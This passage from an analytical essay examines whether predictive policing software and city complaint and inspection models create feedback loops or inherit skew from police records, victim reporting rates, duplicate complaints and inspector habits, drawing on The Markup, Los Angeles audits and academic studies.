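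Across all block groups, the rank correlation between predictions and race was fairly weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the correlation in the median jurisdiction was 0.16 for the Black share of the population, 0.14 for the Latino share and −0.26 for the White share. But block groups are much larger than the prediction boxes, so these figures may obscure differences between streets. The reporters also looked at individual blocks within 46 mostly White block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of them, the predictions fell most often on blocks with a higher share of Black or Latino residents.

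The software predicted crime in some places almost constantly. In Jacksonville, Texas, it predicted an assault at one public housing complex 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the predictions repeated because the city had set up too many daily shifts.

In ten jurisdictions, the reporters did not find the usual differences in race and income. Many of the boxes in Farmers Branch, Texas, covered car parks at shops and sports fields in richer, Whiter areas, because thieves often target parked cars.

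PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said it included reports the company had generated for internal tests after some customers left. The reporters had already removed predictions from outside the dates when each force said it was using the software. To explain the pattern, MacDonald said some areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime.

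That explanation is plausible for burglary, but some forces used the software for other offences. In Piscataway, New Jersey, it made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences. MacDonald said the company advised customers to leave out offences without a clear victim, where officers have discretion, but that each force decided for itself.

### Three towns with the same predictions

The leak shows that the predictions were concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, but concentration can have several causes. Suppose three towns each have two districts, A and B, and the software forecasts next month's crime from last month's records:

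| Town | Underlying incidents in A and B | Reported by residents | Discovered by patrols | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 and 100 | 60 and 40 | 0 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| Second | 100 and 100 | 60 and 40 | 0 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| Third | 100 and 100 | 40 and 40 | 20 and 0 | 60 and 40 |

In the first town, district A has more crime. In the second, the districts have equal crime, but A's residents are more willing to call the police. In the third, A has the higher count only because the patrols go there. The software would give A 60% of the predicted crime in all three towns, and an analyst with only the predictions couldn't tell the towns apart.

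Predictions that stay steady over time don't rule out a feedback loop. If the third town keeps its patrols in A, its split stays at 60 to 40 every month, as in the first town. Growing concentration doesn't prove a loop either, because crime in A may really be rising. The Markup added up each area's predictions over the whole period, so its comparison can't show whether they became more concentrated. The leaked files contain dates, so another researcher could check.

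### Whether officers followed the predictions

The Markup tried to learn what police did with the forecasts. PredPol's software could log when officers entered a box and how long they stayed, which the company called "dosage". Nearly every force refused to release these logs or said it no longer had them.

Arrest records from eleven police forces provided an indirect test. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. The most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction, whether or not the software had flagged them that day. Officers may have mostly ignored the predictions, or they may have gone to the flagged areas without making additional arrests.

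Comments from some forces support the first explanation. Only 13 of the 38 replied to questions, and 11 of those had stopped using PredPol. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers. The sheriff's office in Boone County, Indiana, used them to get a general sense of where crime was happening. But police in Decatur, Georgia, said the software did help them decide where to patrol.

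The clearest case of unused predictions is Plainfield, New Jersey, the only place that released enough logs to study. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,760 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Officers had visited the predicted location during the predicted shift in only 129 cases. Police officials said those visits were coincidences, because the force had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols.

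Plainfield's predictions presumably also fell more heavily on poorer and less White areas, because it isn't among the ten jurisdictions where the 2021 analysis did not find that pattern. If the officials are right, the software's influence on patrols can't explain the pattern, so the causes must be real differences in crime, who calls the police, or where officers were already patrolling.

The Plainfield study is better known for its result on accuracy. An accompanying news story, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reports that the algorithm was right less than 1% of the time. For robbery and aggravated assault, 0.6% of predictions matched a reported crime in type, place and time, compared with 0.1% for burglary.

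These success rates are low mostly because the software made so many predictions. It issued 80 a day, while the city recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types in about ten months, or slightly more than one a day. Even if each crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup describes the predictions as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, though it gives no score for randomly placed boxes.

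The study also can't show whether patrols raised the number of recorded crimes. None of the 81 visited robbery, assault or burglary boxes had a matching crime report, but with so few boxes, the expected number of matches was less than one at the rates found elsewhere in the city. The city's crime reports also didn't indicate whether an officer or a member of the public first reported each crime.

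### Drive-by patrols in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that officers made 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol boxes in January 2019. About 74% lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less. The review concludes that in most cases officers were probably just driving through or past.

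An officer who drives through a box in 30 seconds is unlikely to discover much. By then the department was using PredPol only for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles, which owners usually report themselves. The software also used ten years of records, up from one year in the earlier trial, so a single month made up less than 1% of the data, although PredPol's formula gives recent events more weight. These facts suggest a weak feedback loop, but this is an inference from how the department used the system, because nobody counted the incidents that officers discovered during these visits.

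Other police forces asked officers to make longer visits. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes complaints from officers in Burbank, California, who had to spend 45 minutes in each of three boxes. They said the software often sent them to obvious places such as shopping centres, and sometimes to their own police station after a surge of reports there.

Police stations also distorted the Los Angeles logs. One box had 458 recorded visits in a month and another had 189, and both contained police buildings. Five visits supposedly lasted more than ten hours, but activity logs showed that the officers had been working elsewhere.

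The department had two systems for measuring time in the boxes, and their totals differed widely. The first relied on officers to enter one code when they arrived and another when they left, which they could easily forget. The second used vehicle GPS. For 2018, the first system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and the second recorded 901. In the Harbor area, the first recorded only 9 hours and the second recorded 373.

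According to the first system, patrol time in PredPol boxes rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018, while vehicle crime fell by 3%. The Office of the Inspector General did not treat this as evidence that the patrols worked, because the logs were unreliable and it couldn't separate the software's effect from other influences on crime.

The same review covers Operation LASER, a separate Los Angeles programme aimed at gun and gang violence. Officers patrolled selected zones, and the department counted a police car's time in a zone even when the car was parked and empty. Such cars accounted for 51% of the 138,498 hours logged in 2018. Three of the zones contained police facilities, and cars parked there may have contributed up to a third of the total.

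Errors like these would badly distort a measurement of how much patrols add to the crime records. A parked car may deter some offenders, but it adds no discovered incidents to the records. If parked cars account for half of the logged hours, dividing discovered incidents by logged hours will make real patrols look about half as productive as they are.

### A loop written into the rules

LASER also kept lists of "Chronic Offenders", and the scoring rules for these lists contained a feedback loop. Analysts gave people points for gang membership, for being on parole or probation, and for past violence or gun arrests. They added one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years, which department staff defined as a recorded street interview involving a gun. The 12 people with the most points in each area went onto a bulletin for patrol officers, who could use it to look for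 them.

A person on the list was therefore more likely to be stopped, and a stop could add a point that helped keep them on it, creating a feedback loop that targeted people rather than places.

It is less clear how often this happened. Most of the 637 people in the database had fewer than five such contacts, though several had between 20 and 45. When officers tried to find someone for a parole or probation check or similar contact, they failed about 70% of the time. For about half of the database entries, the inspector general couldn't tell whether LASER had prompted the police action. The department proposed removing police contacts from the scoring. It later ended the programme, saying its data was inconsistent, according to Government Technology.

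### Arrests after the Los Angeles rollout

Isaac, who also co-wrote the Oakland simulation paper, used Los Angeles arrest records to study whether PredPol had changed police behaviour. The study covers the three divisions in the randomised trial. It sorts their census block groups into four equal sets by the amount of crime recorded before the rollout, then compares monthly arrest rates before and after it.

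In the quarter of block groups with the most past crime, arrest rates changed as follows:

| Division | Black residents | Latino residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 47.5% higher | 25% higher | 48.4% higher |
| Southwest | 38% higher | 45% higher | Lower |
| North Hollywood | 55.5% higher | 44.1% higher | 36.9% higher |

This study comes closest, of the studies of deployed systems described here, to following a loop over time. In Foothill, the increase for Black residents occurred only in the areas with the most past crime, as we would expect if the software were sending officers back there. Isaac concludes that officers were responding to old patterns of crime and that PredPol amplified existing differences.

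But the comparison has no control group, such as divisions without PredPol, so arrests may have risen for other reasons. In Southwest, arrest rates for Black and Latino residents rose by at least 20% in all four groups of areas, including those with the least past crime, which looks more like a general increase than a response to the boxes. The dissertation also gives the same arrest rates for Black residents in Foothill and North Hollywood, 427 per 100,000 before and 644 after, but different percentage increases, so at least one of these results is wrong.

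Isaac also reanalysed the trial's arrests inside the boxes, where the original study had found no significant difference in ethnic mix. He divided the arrests by each group's population and concluded that Black arrest rates had risen significantly on days with the algorithm's map. Each group's population was the same on both kinds of day, so dividing by it can't change the percentage increase, but it can distort the statistical test. Isaac seems to have run the test on the rates as if they were numbers of arrests. If a group has 5,000 members, two arrests become 40 per 100,000 and nine become 180, and a test that treats 40 and 180 as numbers of arrests will greatly overstate the statistical significance of the difference.

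Even if the software led to more arrests, few of them could have affected its forecasts of burglary and vehicle crime. In Foothill, about 41% of arrests during the deployment were for quality-of-life offences such as loitering and drug possession, and fewer than 11% were for property crime.

### Altered crime counts

Isaac's dissertation also examines whether the rollout gave police a reason to manipulate crime figures. The concern came from Compstat, a system of regular meetings at which police leaders question commanders about local crime counts. According to the dissertation, newspaper reporters found that Los Angeles police had wrongly downgraded more than 14,000 violent crimes since 2005. If officers under pressure to show results record an area's serious assaults as minor ones, forecasts of serious violence there will be too low, which can draw patrols away from where they are needed.

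Isaac tested for manipulation by looking at the last digits of property crime counts. In large, honest counts, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, but people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. Isaac calculated how far each month's digits were from an even split. He then used a segmented regression, which fits a trend line and checks whether it jumps or changes slope at a given date.

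The departure from an even split rose slightly during deployment in all three divisions, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The largest was 4.0 points, with a standard error of 4.5. In North Hollywood, the digits became steadily less evenly distributed after the trial. Isaac writes that this trend is significant at the 5% level, but the results show significance only at the 10% level.

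The method also needs larger counts than the data file contains. Each reporting district has about 15 crimes of all kinds per month, and fewer property crimes. If a district usually has three or four burglaries, its count will often end in a 3 or a 4 even if no one manipulated the data. That could explain why the digits 1, 2 and 3 made up more than half of the total in Foothill. The test is therefore poor evidence of manipulation, and it provides no information about where officers patrolled.

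### Records from periods of unlawful policing

Forecasts can also reproduce errors in records made long before the software was introduced. New York's marijuana arrests show how closely records can follow police strategy. Isaac cites research by Golub and colleagues, who found that arrests for marijuana possession in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after police began to concentrate on minor offences. Such arrests by officers in public housing rose from none to 3,769, while those by transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. A program trained on the later records would have identified public housing, but not the subway, as a centre of marijuana use.

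*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine of them, the forecasting system had access to records from the period of misconduct.

Police can have tainted records available without using them in a forecasting system, and the evidence of use varies greatly among the three cases that Richardson and colleagues examine most closely. In Chicago, they found that the tainted records went directly into the city's system. GlobalSpec's *Study: "Dirty data" taints predictive policing software* adds that the system flagged largely the same demographic group that the US Justice Department had identified as the target of biased policing. In New Orleans, Richardson and colleagues describe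 an extremely high risk that police had used or could use such records, but they don't establish that police did so. In Maricopa County, Arizona, there was extensive evidence of misconduct, but too little public information about the forecasting systems to judge the risk.

The study documents inherited skew in Chicago and a risk of it in the other places. It doesn't test for a feedback loop, which would require comparing successive forecasts and patrols.

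Errors in police records can also make an area look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Richardson and colleagues report that some New York commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims of serious crimes not to file complaints, while officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. A model can't easily separate such records from accurate ones, because nothing in the database marks them as false.

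Court supervision can stop police misconduct, but Richardson and colleagues point out that the records made during it usually stay in the database. If a system uses the past ten years of data, as PredPol did in Los Angeles, those records can influence forecasts for a decade after the misconduct ends.

### Forecasting in British forces

The same concern about inherited data is central to the debate in Britain. Amnesty International UK's report *Automated Racism* (2025) argues that police have built predictive policing systems on discriminatory data and that the systems make racism worse. Amnesty found that at least 33 forces, almost three-quarters of the national total, had used them, including the Metropolitan Police and West Midlands Police.

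That count shows that forecasting is common, but it doesn't measure the strength of any inherited skew or feedback loop. Both could differ widely among the 33 forces, and even between two models in the same force, depending on whether the records come from stops or victims' calls.

### Which records would reveal a loop

A stronger test would need the predictions, reliable logs of where officers went, and crime records that show who first raised each incident. None of the American investigations had all three:

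| Investigation | Predictions | Where officers went | Who first raised each incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Markup, 38 jurisdictions | Yes | Almost no logs | No |
| The Markup, Plainfield | Yes | Yes, but very few visits | No |
| Inspector general, Los Angeles | Boxes visited in one month | Yes, but the logs conflict | No |
| Isaac, Los Angeles | No | No | No |
| Richardson and colleagues | No | No | No |

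An analyst who has divided the incidents by source could run the forecast twice, once with all records and once with only those that began with a call from the public. In the third invented town, district A's lead over district B would disappear in the second run, because residents reported 40 incidents in each district. If a real city's map hardly changed between the two runs, discovered incidents could not be keeping the patrols in place.

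Los Angeles police already collect some of the data needed to separate discovered incidents from reported ones. Officers use one status code when they respond to a radio call and another for activity they start themselves, such as a pedestrian stop. The inspector general used these codes to break down how officers spent their time in the LASER zones. If the department attached the same codes to individual crime records, it could identify most discovered incidents.

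With reliable deployment logs, an analyst could also estimate how much patrols add to the records without having to run a randomised trial. Los Angeles officers visited PredPol boxes only when they weren't busy with calls, so some boxes must have gone unvisited, and these could serve as a comparison. The analyst would have to allow for officers being busier when there is more crime.

Dividing the records by source still wouldn't distinguish the first town from the second, because residents' reports are the same in both. Telling the towns apart would require a measure of crime from outside police records, such as a victim survey.

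## What victim surveys, complaint records and inspections show

Companies that sell forecasting software answer most criticism of feedback loops by saying that their forecasts rely on crimes victims reported, so it makes little difference where officers have been. PredPol has said it leaves out drug offences, traffic citations and arrests, and Azavea, which created HunchLab, has said its crime data came from victims' reports. The defence has some merit, because patrols add few burglaries to the records. But if victims in one neighbourhood are less willing to call the police than victims in another, the counts are wrong even if patrols have no effect on them.

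Victim surveys can measure differences in how often victims report crimes to the police. In the US government's survey for 2018, victims had reported 63% of robberies but only 38% of simple assaults. A forecast of a single offence goes wrong when victims report that offence more in one place than in another, not when they report it more than other offences. Few surveys interview enough people to measure differences between places within a city.

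### Victims' reports in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested the companies' defence with one of the exceptions, a survey from Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce had asked roughly 10,000 residents of 19 districts about crime in the first half of 2014. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported it.

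The survey gives rates for whole districts, not the time and place of each crime, so the researchers simulated individual crimes. They first used a self-exciting process to generate candidate crimes across a map of the city over six simulated years. In each district, they then kept a random selection, sized to match the district's population and its share of victims, as the underlying incidents. From these they drew a second random selection, based on the district's reporting rate, as the reported incidents.

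Akpinar and colleagues fitted a model much like PredPol's to each set of crimes, using about four years of data. For each of the next 189 days, each model selected the 50 one-kilometre cells with the highest forecasts as hot spots. The model fitted to all crimes selected about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model fitted only to reported crimes selected too few in Usaquén, where victims reported least, averaging 20.4% of the true number. In Kennedy it selected 126.1% of the true number, or about three cells too many each day.

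The survey rates explain why:

| District | Victims per 1,000 residents | Share of victims who reported | Reports per 1,000 residents | True crime a cell needed to become a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 120 | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 140 | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |

The last column gives crimes per day in a simulated city with one-fortieth of Bogotá's population. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would send a patrol there.

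The size of these errors depends on uncertain survey figures. If the chamber of commerce interviewed equal numbers in each district, Usaquén's reporting rate comes from about 95 victims, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The simulation treats the rates as exact, so chance may account for some of the differences between districts. Still, a city with real differences of this size would have the same problem. Semsar and colleagues applied one reporting rate to every neighbourhood in Baltimore and acknowledge that varying it would change their results.

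Poor areas do not always report less crime than wealthy ones. In Bogotá, reporting rates were below the average of 22.7% both in Usaquén, one of the wealthiest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, one of the poorest, where the rate was 17%. The districts that got too many hot spots were mostly middle-class or working-class. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén has more burglary and theft than other districts, and that victims may consider these crimes less serious. They also cite an American study of assaults in which the reporting rate was highest, at 44%, when both victim and offender were Black.

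Knowing the reporting rates only partly corrects the forecasts. Akpinar and colleagues divided each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate, which brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number. But the correction multiplies every cell in a district by the same factor, so it can't identify which cells lost the most reports, and the model still often chose the wrong cells. Another drawback of real surveys is that they usually record where victims live, not where the crime happened.

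### Whether policing changes what victims report

The Bogotá simulation shows forecasts inheriting skew from the incident data they are based on. It contains no feedback loop, because the forecasts did not change where officers went, reporting rates stayed fixed, and patrols did not prevent any crime.

Victims' reports could still create a feedback loop if policing changed people's willingness to call the police. The evidence is mixed. Levitt's estimates suggested that victims report slightly more crimes when a city has more officers, which would help keep patrols where they are. But Akpinar and colleagues cite research by Lee Ann Slocum which found that people whom the police had stopped or approached were less likely to report later crimes, with a stronger effect for African Americans and poorer people. Heavy patrolling could then reduce an area's count of reported crimes without making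 it safer, much as police violence may have done in the disputed Milwaukee study.

Some modellers now account for changes in reporting. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates Bolivia, makes reporting depend on trust in institutions. It tracks crimes and reports separately, so a rise in recorded crime after a reform doesn't automatically count as a rise in crime. The model assumes the link between trust and reporting and does not establish it.

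Police may also accept reports from some groups more readily than from others. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives an example from Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and have their reports accepted. Police tended to reject reports from the white working class, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. The last two groups would both have low counts, but a campaign to encourage reporting would do little for the group whose reports police tended to reject.

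Without a survey, an analyst can look for districts whose records differ from those of similar places. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a way to do this, but warns that such a difference is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

### Using duplicate reports to measure delay

Cities that rely on complaint lines have the same difficulty. A district with few complaints about fallen trees may have few fallen trees, or residents who seldom call. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that a count of reported problems alone can't separate the two explanations. The paper's solution uses duplicate reports of the same problem, which cities often log and then ignore.

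The first report proves that the problem exists. From then on, the city can count how quickly further reports arrive. If reports about a problem come in at random at a steady rate $\lambda$, the average wait for the first one is $1/\lambda$, the same as the average gap between later ones. The city never sees the first wait, because it doesn't know when the tree fell, but it can estimate that wait from the later gaps:

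$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{total number of further reports}}{\text{total time between first reports and inspections}}$$

Here is an invented example in which inspectors reach every tree five days after the first report:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Known dangerous trees | 20 | 20 |
| Total days between first report and inspection | 100 | 100 |
| Further reports in that time | 50 | 10 |
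| Further reports per tree per day | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Estimated average wait for the first report | 2 days | 10 days |

Both districts have 20 dangerous trees on file, but residents of B take five times as long to report one, so some trees in B may never be reported. If an unreported tree stops being dangerous after ten days, perhaps because a neighbour removes the branch, the city would miss under 1% of cases in A and 37% in B. District B would then have had about 32 dangerous trees. This estimate depends on how long problems last, which duplicate reports don't provide.

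The choice of when to stop counting also matters, because an analyst who always stopped just before the second report would find no duplicates. Liu and colleagues stopped at the first inspection or repair, or after 100 days if neither had happened.

The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Root damage to pavements or sewers, which is harder to notice, went unreported for an estimated 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Some small areas reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. Reporting was faster where incomes were higher and more residents were white or had degrees, and these patterns persisted after the researchers allowed for population density.

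The number of recorded problems was a poor guide to how quickly an area reported them. Areas that reported quickly had slightly fewer recorded problems per tree than areas that reported slowly, so a city that treated every low count as under-reporting would often have picked the wrong areas.

Liu and colleagues checked their predicted delays against a tropical storm that brought down many trees at a known time. When they sorted the storm's incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation for individual incidents was only 0.20, so the method is useful for comparing districts but not for estimating when a particular tree fell. Comparisons between places are also more reliable than the estimated delays in days, because the model assumes that about two-thirds of the New York incidents could never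 have received a second report.

Slow reporting explained only part of the disadvantage. In the most dangerous cases, about two days passed between the incident and the repair in Manhattan, and 14 in Queens, including the waits for a report, an inspector and a work crew. In the Bronx, the city was slow to complete repairs even though residents reported problems quickly.

In Chicago, Liu and colleagues analysed about 949,000 requests about roads, lights and water. Residents reported open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting speed again varied widely between areas. They describe the results as largely consistent with New York's, but their estimates for income and education are in the opposite direction. Chicago areas with higher incomes or more graduates reported problems about 5% more slowly for a typical difference between areas. A city therefore can't assume that New York's pattern holds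 when correcting its own records.

### Checking complaints against inspections

Researchers can use duplicate reports for potholes and fallen trees, because strangers come across them independently. For bed bugs and other problems inside a home, researchers need other evidence of where the problems are.

Scheduled inspections can reveal problems that nobody reported, since they don't depend on complaints. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) comb
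ines 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million ratings from inspections covering streets, parks, rats, food and consumer businesses. The researchers excluded inspections made in response to complaints. The rat data didn't record why an inspector had come, so they kept only visits made in the same week as visits to many nearby buildings, a sign that the inspector was working block by block.

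Among areas with equally good ratings, residents complained more in those that were richer, denser, whiter, older or more educated. Residents also complained more where conditions were worse, so complaints carry information about real problems. But the predictions of a model trained only on complaints correlated poorly with the inspection ratings. Adding ratings to the training data made the correlation 5.3 times as high. Balachandar and colleagues also cite a study of Washington, D.C., in which complaints about rodents were a poor predictor of what inspectors found.

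Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, looked for New York buildings where tenants lacked heat or hot water but did not complain. They predicted violations from features of each building, such as its age, value and boiler, then checked which buildings had produced complaints. In 19,317 buildings, or 13.8% of the total, the model predicted a violation but nobody had complained. Another 7,498 had complaints but no predicted violation. Those 19,317 buildings were in areas with lower rents and incomes and more people who spoke limited English.

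The first figure probably overstates how many tenants lacked heat but did not complain. The model was right only 75% of the time. It predicted violations in about 34,000 buildings, nearly a quarter of the total, although the city had issued violations to only about 5% of buildings over the previous three years. Many of the 19,317 must have been false alarms. The model was also trained on past violations, so if inspectors had found most of those by answering complaints, its predictions would partly reflect who complained.

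### Inferring floods that nobody reported

After a storm, a city can't wait for scheduled inspections to find flooding. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) inferred unreported flooding from reports nearby, since floods spread across neighbouring streets. If residents have reported flooding in every surrounding area, an area with no reports has probably flooded too.

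Their model gives each census tract in New York a hidden state, flooded or dry, which tends to match its neighbours'. A dry tract never produces a report, and a flooded one produces a report with probability $\psi$, which depends on who lives there. Let $p$ be the chance of a flood judging from the neighbours alone. If no report arrives, the chance becomes

$$\frac{p(1-\psi)}{p(1-\psi) + (1-p)}$$

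When $p$ is 60%, the absence of reports lowers the chance of a flood to 23% if the reporting rate is 80%, but only to 53% if the rate is 25%. The need for an inspection can therefore differ greatly between two tracts that have no reports and the same neighbours.

Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to the first few hours of reports after Hurricane Ida in 2021, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had reported a flood. They then considered how the city might allocate 100 inspections among the tracts without reports. When the model assumed the same reporting rate everywhere, non-white residents and people without a high school degree received less than their share of the inspections. Letting the rate vary brought the allocation closer to the demographic makeup of those tracts. Using combined data from three storms, they estimated that the average reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than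 for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents.

Nobody checked these inferences against a map of actual floods. Both versions predicted later reports about equally well, and better than simpler methods, but later reports come from the same residents and omit the same floods. An allocation that mirrors the population may also be wrong, because water collects in low places regardless of who lives there. In tests on artificial floods in the real city, the version with varying rates scored 0.64 at ranking flooded tracts above dry ones, and the alternatives scored about 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the version with varying rates would still send many inspectors to dry streets.

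The results for renters also differ between the two New York studies. Areas with more renters reported tree problems faster but were less likely to report floods, so a correction for one kind of complaint may be wrong for another, even within one city.

### Past complaints in a 2026 design

Designers of new systems still use complaint counts, although they know about these problems. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes software to sort complaints for New York's Department of Buildings. Its inputs for housing complaints include complaint counts from earlier periods, rolling averages and a measure of how often complaints recur. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Part of the reward is for treating richer and poorer areas equally.

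The study found in historical records that, under current practice, complaints from the poorest areas led to fewer correct escalations than complaints from the richest, even after the researchers allowed for severity. The software's results come from tests on old records and, for heating complaints, from a simulated agency that handled up to four complaints a day. In that simulation, the best program resolved about 101 violations in a year, compared with 80 for random choices. For lift complaints, the department's existing rule scored better than the new programs. No agency has used the software to decide real cases.

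Aldridge and colleagues warn that such a system would create a feedback loop in which neglected areas gradually disappear from view, but they didn't simulate the loop.

Their correction for under-reporting has a more basic fault, because it reverses the logic of the method the paper cites from Liu and colleagues. It estimates an area's reporting rate as one minus the share of complaints that are duplicates. In the invented districts above, A has 50 duplicates among 70 complaints, which gives a reporting rate of 29%, and B has 10 among 30, which gives 67%. Dividing complaints by these rates produces estimates of 245 problems in A and 45 in B. Yet A's residents report quickly, so a city that adopted the correction would shift inspectors away from B, where problems are more likely to go unseen. The paper describes the correction as part of its method in one section and as a priority for future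 work in another, so it may not have affected the results.

### Whether a good response brings more complaints

A complaint line produces a feedback loop only if the city's response changes how often people complain. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto studied this using records from FixMyStreet, a British website where people report potholes and similar problems. Users whose first report led to a repair were more likely to send another. The repair may not have caused all of this difference, since people who report easily fixed problems may differ from other users.

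Evidence that neglect makes people stop complaining is weaker. Tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn told Aldridge and colleagues that they were frustrated when the city acknowledged complaints but took no visible action. Frustration could well lead tenants to stop calling, but the researchers didn't measure whether it did.

If unanswered complaints discourage people from reporting problems, complaint counts could fall quickly. For example, a district that files 20 complaints a month, gets no repairs, and loses a tenth of its complaints each month as people give up would file about 11 a month after six months. In the city's database, this would look like an improvement, and the district would fall further down the list for repairs.

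But neglect also leaves problems unrepaired, and Balachandar and colleagues found more complaints where conditions were worse. A broken boiler that bothers one tenant in October may bother the whole building by January. The added complaints work against the feedback loop, much as deterrence does in policing. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to follow the same residents after the city had fixed some of the problems they reported and ignored others.

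### When the count depends on the inspector

Records that staff create themselves have a different weakness, as food inspections in Chicago show. In 2015 the city built a model to predict which restaurants would have critical violations, the kind most likely to make diners ill, so that inspectors could visit those restaurants first. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the model.

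The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups by how often they cited critical violations. The strictest group cited them in 40.8% of inspections and the most lenient in 2.5%. To check whether the groups had visited different restaurants, Singh and colleagues looked only at restaurants that inspectors from at least two groups had visited. The rates barely changed (40.2% and 2.5%), so differences between inspectors accounted for most of the gap.

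The model used both the inspector's group and the violations found on the last visit. According to its published weights, replacing the most lenient group with the strictest multiplies the odds of a critical violation by about 17, while a critical violation on the previous visit multiplies them by only 1.35. The forecast therefore depended largely on which inspector would make the visit, and even the restaurant's own history partly reflected which inspector had come last time.

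This led to geographic differences because inspectors worked in particular parts of the city, with the strictest group mainly in the north and centre. In simulations, inspectors scheduled by the model's scores found violations about seven days sooner on average, but in two of the city's nine regions they took at least ten days longer than average to find them. The original schedule had treated all regions about equally. When Singh and colleagues used the scores only to reorder each group's own inspections, this removed most of the regional gap and some of the gain in speed.

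Part of that gain may have been impossible to achieve, because the simulated schedule put the strict inspectors' visits first. They would have had to do months of work in a few weeks while their colleagues waited.

Singh and colleagues mention the risk of a feedback loop but don't test for one. It should be weak here because Chicago inspects each restaurant once or twice a year regardless of its score. The model changes only the order of inspections, so every restaurant stays in the data. If a city used the same scores to decide which restaurants to skip, a lenient inspector's clean report could keep a dirty kitchen from being inspected again for years.

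Some inspectors prefer to teach owners and have them correct faults on the spot, which may protect diners just as well, so a low citation rate doesn't prove that an inspector misses things. But a count of violations depends on the inspector's habits as well as the state of the kitchen. Inspectors' habits may also affect the scheduled inspections that Balachandar and colleagues treat as unbiased, and the random inspections that a city might use to correct its complaint data.

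### Unwanted patrols and missing repairs

Errors of the same size can cause very different harm, depending on which service the city is allocating. Clearing trees sooner in Manhattan than in Queens does not harm Manhattan's residents, but it leaves some people in Queens walking under a dangerous branch for another week or two. The Bogotá result involves harm in both places. When a forecast leads police to send extra officers to Kennedy, some residents may welcome them, but others may face stops and searches they would not have faced elsewhere. Meanwhile, victims in Usaquén get less protection than the crime there would justify.

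Correcting the error also carries different risks for inspections and policing. An inspector who visits a street with no complaints after a storm and finds it dry has wasted a trip. If a corrected forecast sends officers to a neighbourhood where few people report crime, they may meet residents who had reasons for not calling them. If Slocum's finding holds there, more stops would make those residents even less likely to report crime, and the forecast would need a larger correction after the next survey.

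Restaurant inspections fall somewhere between the two. An early visit protects diners but may lead to a fine for the owner, and the next forecast uses whatever a strict inspector recorded. A schedule can therefore be fair to diners but unfair to restaurants, or the reverse. Singh and colleagues judged fairness by how long local diners waited for an inspection, while earlier critics of the Chicago model had argued that it was unfair to the restaurants.

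## Technical remedies and how well they work

An agency can interrupt a feedback loop by correcting its records before using them in a forecast, sending some staff to places the forecast doesn't rank highly, leaving out the records that depend most on its own deployments, or limiting how unequal the allocation can become. Researchers have developed methods for all of these, but they have tested most of them only in simulations.

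### Discarding some of the discovered incidents

In the urn model, patrols concentrate in one area because more visits produce more records, even if a visit there yields hardly more incidents than a visit elsewhere. Ensign and colleagues remove this effect by discarding some records of discovered incidents before the forecasting program uses them. The force keeps each record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols.

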